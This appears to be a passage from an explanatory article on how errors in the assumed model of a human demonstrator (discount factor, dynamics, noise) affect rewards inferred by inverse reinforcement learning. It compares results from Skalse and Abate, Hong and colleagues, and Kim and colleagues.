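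| Soft-optimal | No simple description | Wrong temperature only |

Assuming the wrong temperature is harmless because it only changes the scale of the recovered reward. In the two-state example, an observer who assumes a temperature of 2 instead of 1 concludes that B is better than A by 2 instead of 1, which doesn't change any decision.

A wrong discount factor or wrong dynamics can do much more damage. In 2023, Skalse and Abate expected a nearly correct discount factor to lead to nearly correct rankings of policies. In a 2024 paper, they proved that this isn't guaranteed for a learner that may choose any reward. They measured the distance between two rewards after removing everything that doesn't affect the ranking of policies, including shaping and scale. This distance is 0 if the rankings are the same and 1 if they are opposite. However small the error in the discount factor, the distance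 can be at least 0.5, which means an angle of 60 degrees between the two standardised rewards.

The two-state example shows how this happens. The true discount factor is 0.5, but the observer assumes 0.51. Every reward that fits the observed policy then has the form

$$\hat R(s,a) = \log \pi(a \mid s) + v(s) - 0.51\, v(s')$$

where $s'$ is the next state. The observer may choose any $v$, so let it be 0 for A and 1,000 for B. For an agent with the true discount factor, $v(s) - 0.5\,v(s')$ is a shaping term and makes no difference. The remaining $-0.01\,v(s')$ is a penalty of 10 for heading to B. The agent goes to A and stays there, although the demonstrator preferred B.

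A wrong model of the dynamics can cause the same trouble if the reward depends on the next state. Suppose the observer thinks an action leads to X or Y with equal probability, and assigns a reward of 1,000 to reaching X and −1,000 to reaching Y. These rewards average to zero under the observer's model, but if the true probability of X is 51%, the action earns an average of 20.

Both examples need enormous rewards that almost cancel. If the observer requires the reward to depend only on the state, assuming 0.51 instead of 0.5 gives a difference of 0.98 between B and A instead of 1. Skalse and Abate acknowledge that restricting the rewards could avoid some of their negative results, but only if the true reward satisfies the restriction.

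Small errors in the policy, such as those that come from a limited sample, can also reverse the inferred preference. If B is better than A by 0.01, the soft-optimal demonstrator heads for B 50.1% of the time. If B is worse by 0.01, the figure is 49.9%, so an error of 0.2 percentage points in the observed frequency is enough to cause the reversal. Skalse and Abate prove that every model in which the policy varies continuously with the reward has this weakness. It is most serious for demonstrators whose behaviour barely depends on the reward. At the original frequency of 62%, the same error changes the estimated difference by only about 2%.

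### A more favourable bound

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) reach a much more optimistic conclusion in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*. They measure error in the demonstrator model by the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the real and assumed policies, and error in the reward by the squared distance between the true parameters $\theta^*$ and the estimated parameters $\tilde\theta$.

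Hong and colleagues first show that when actions are continuous, a demonstrator can be arbitrarily close to the assumed model and still produce data that lead to a very large error in the inferred reward. Their construction changes the demonstrator's probabilities at exactly the actions that appear in the dataset, which they argue is unlikely to happen in practice.

To exclude such cases, they assume that the log-probability of every action is strongly concave in the reward parameters, with curvature of at least $c$. The expected error then satisfies

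$$E\,\|\tilde\theta - \theta^*\|^2 \;\le\; \frac{2}{c}\; E_s\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi^*(\cdot \mid s)\,\|\,\tilde\pi(\cdot \mid s)\big)\Big]$$

where $\pi^*$ is the demonstrator's real policy, $\tilde\pi$ is the assumed one, and the average on the right is over states the demonstrator visits. Improving the model of the demonstrator therefore lowers the limit on the error in the reward.

Taken literally, the assumption fails if the parameters don't affect the choice in even one state, such as a trap with no way out. Positive curvature on average would presumably be enough. The paper also bounds the divergence that a wrong discount factor can cause, but this bound is very loose. With two actions, rewards of at most 1 and discount factors of 0.9 and 0.89, it allows a divergence of 3.6, while a model that guesses at random is never more than 0.69 from any demonstrator.

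The experiments are better evidence. In three gridworlds, the unknown parameter was the reward for reaching a distant goal past lava traps, with a smaller reward available nearby. The simulated demonstrators either underestimated how often their moves would go wrong or gave too little weight to future rewards. In a spacecraft-landing game, the unknown parameter was the position of the landing pad, and the demonstrators either misjudged the engine's power or were still learning to play. In every case, the error in the inferred reward grew gradually with the error in the model of the demonstrator.

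Hong and colleagues then collected landings from ten people, who tended to underestimate gravity and crashed before they had moved far enough sideways. They trained a policy to copy these landings and treated it as the real demonstrator. They started with a model of a near-optimal player and gradually mixed in the copied policy. As the model came closer to human behaviour, the estimate of the landing position improved, with no sudden failures. This is encouraging, but the learner had to infer only one number, and the researchers could improve the model because they already had a copy of the human policy.

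The two groups reach compatible conclusions because they make different assumptions. Hong and colleagues assume that a single reward fits the data best, which rules out the nearly cancelling rewards in the discount example. Skalse and Abate object that in most real problems, several rewards fit equally well.

Hong and colleagues also measure error differently from Skalse and Abate. Confusing a demonstrator for whom B is better than A by 0.01 with one for whom it is worse by 0.01 gives a squared error of 0.0004 on Hong and colleagues' measure and the maximum possible error of 1 on Skalse and Abate's. If the demonstrator is almost indifferent, the smaller figure is the better guide, because the mistake matters very little to them. But a demonstrator who cares a hundred times as much and chooses a hundred times as randomly would behave exactly the same, and the mistake would matter a lot to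 them.

### Learning from several imperfect demonstrators

An alternative is to avoid specifying how people make mistakes and only limit how bad the mistakes are. Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, assume that the learner has an upper limit $\epsilon_k$ on how far each demonstrator $k$ falls short of the best possible return. A reward is feasible if it respects every limit:

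$$\max_\pi J^\pi(r) - J^{\pi_k}(r) \le \epsilon_k \qquad \text{for every demonstrator } k$$

Here $J^\pi(r)$ is the return of policy $\pi$ under reward $r$. These conditions are linear constraints, and each new demonstrator can only shrink the set of feasible rewards.

Suppose a commute has two independent shortcuts, each worth 1. One driver knows only the first and another knows only the second, so each falls 1 short of the optimum. In the pooled data, drivers take each shortcut half the time, so maximum-entropy IRL assigns both a value of zero. The feasible-set approach, with both drivers' shortfalls limited to 1, rules out values above 1 for either shortcut. But it also allows both to be worth −1, so we can't conclude that a driver should take either.

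Kim and colleagues settle such cases by choosing the feasible reward that gives the demonstrators the largest average advantage over a baseline policy known to be worse. In this example, the baseline supplies the essential information. If it takes neither shortcut, the method gives each shortcut a value of 1, and the best route uses both, though neither driver did.

The guarantees cover two situations. In one, some mixture of the demonstrators is close to optimal. In the other, every demonstrator may be poor, but any seriously wrong reward would imply that at least one of them had broken their limit.

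They tested the second situation on a 20 by 20 grid with 20 teleporting portals, using demonstrators who each knew one portal. The score measures how far the truly optimal policy falls short under the learned reward, so lower is better. As the number of demonstrators rose from 1 to 20, the score fell from 0.389 to 0.043, compared with 0.564 to 0.550 for maximum-entropy IRL. In a test with a small language model, five demonstrators each knew how to use one of five arithmetic tools. The learned model preferred the correct response to one with a mistake 64% of the time with one demonstrator and 75% with all five, compared with an average of 32% for maximum-entropy IRL.

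The main weakness is that the limits are hard to choose. A limit that is too low can exclude the true reward, and one that is too high excludes very little. Kim and colleagues suggest starting with high limits and lowering them while checking performance on validation data. This is practical when a task has a measurable result, but it is much harder to say how far a person falls short of their own preferences.

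### Mapped routes and human preferences

These failures matter less for a vehicle on a mapped route. Skalse and Abate distinguish using IRL to imitate behaviour from using it to find out what someone wants, and their warnings concern the second use. A navigation company can compare predicted routes with new trips, and a reward function that predicts those trips well is useful even if it misdescribes the drivers' motives.

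The setting also removes the errors Skalse and Abate found most damaging, because the map supplies the dynamics and a trip with a fixed destination needs no discount factor. In general, though, estimates of how strongly people discount the future vary widely, and people's beliefs about what their actions will do are hidden. Skalse and Abate think a model of human behaviour can never be completely accurate, except possibly in narrow domains.

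Steinhardt and Evans make a similar distinction between kinds of data. When an expert parks a car, a computer can record the states and the signals to the steering and brakes, and a simulator can supply the dynamics. Videos and history books contain far more human behaviour, but they show only part of each situation and don't separate states from actions. Software has become much better at recognising actions in video since they wrote, but recognising an action isn't enough to determine what it reveals. If someone attacks a pilot and the pilot hits back by reflex, an observer still has to decide whether the blow is evidence of the pilot's values.

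Even detailed records of computer use cover only part of what a person does. A website may log that a student reads course notes every evening, but not the exam or job the reading was for. A service may also have brief records of many people instead of long records of a few, which makes it hard to tell whether two people have different goals or are at different stages of the same plan.

Hong and colleagues also mention the difficulty that people want different things. Even with a perfect model of behaviour, inferring each person's reward would not determine whose reward a machine should pursue or how to combine the rewards.
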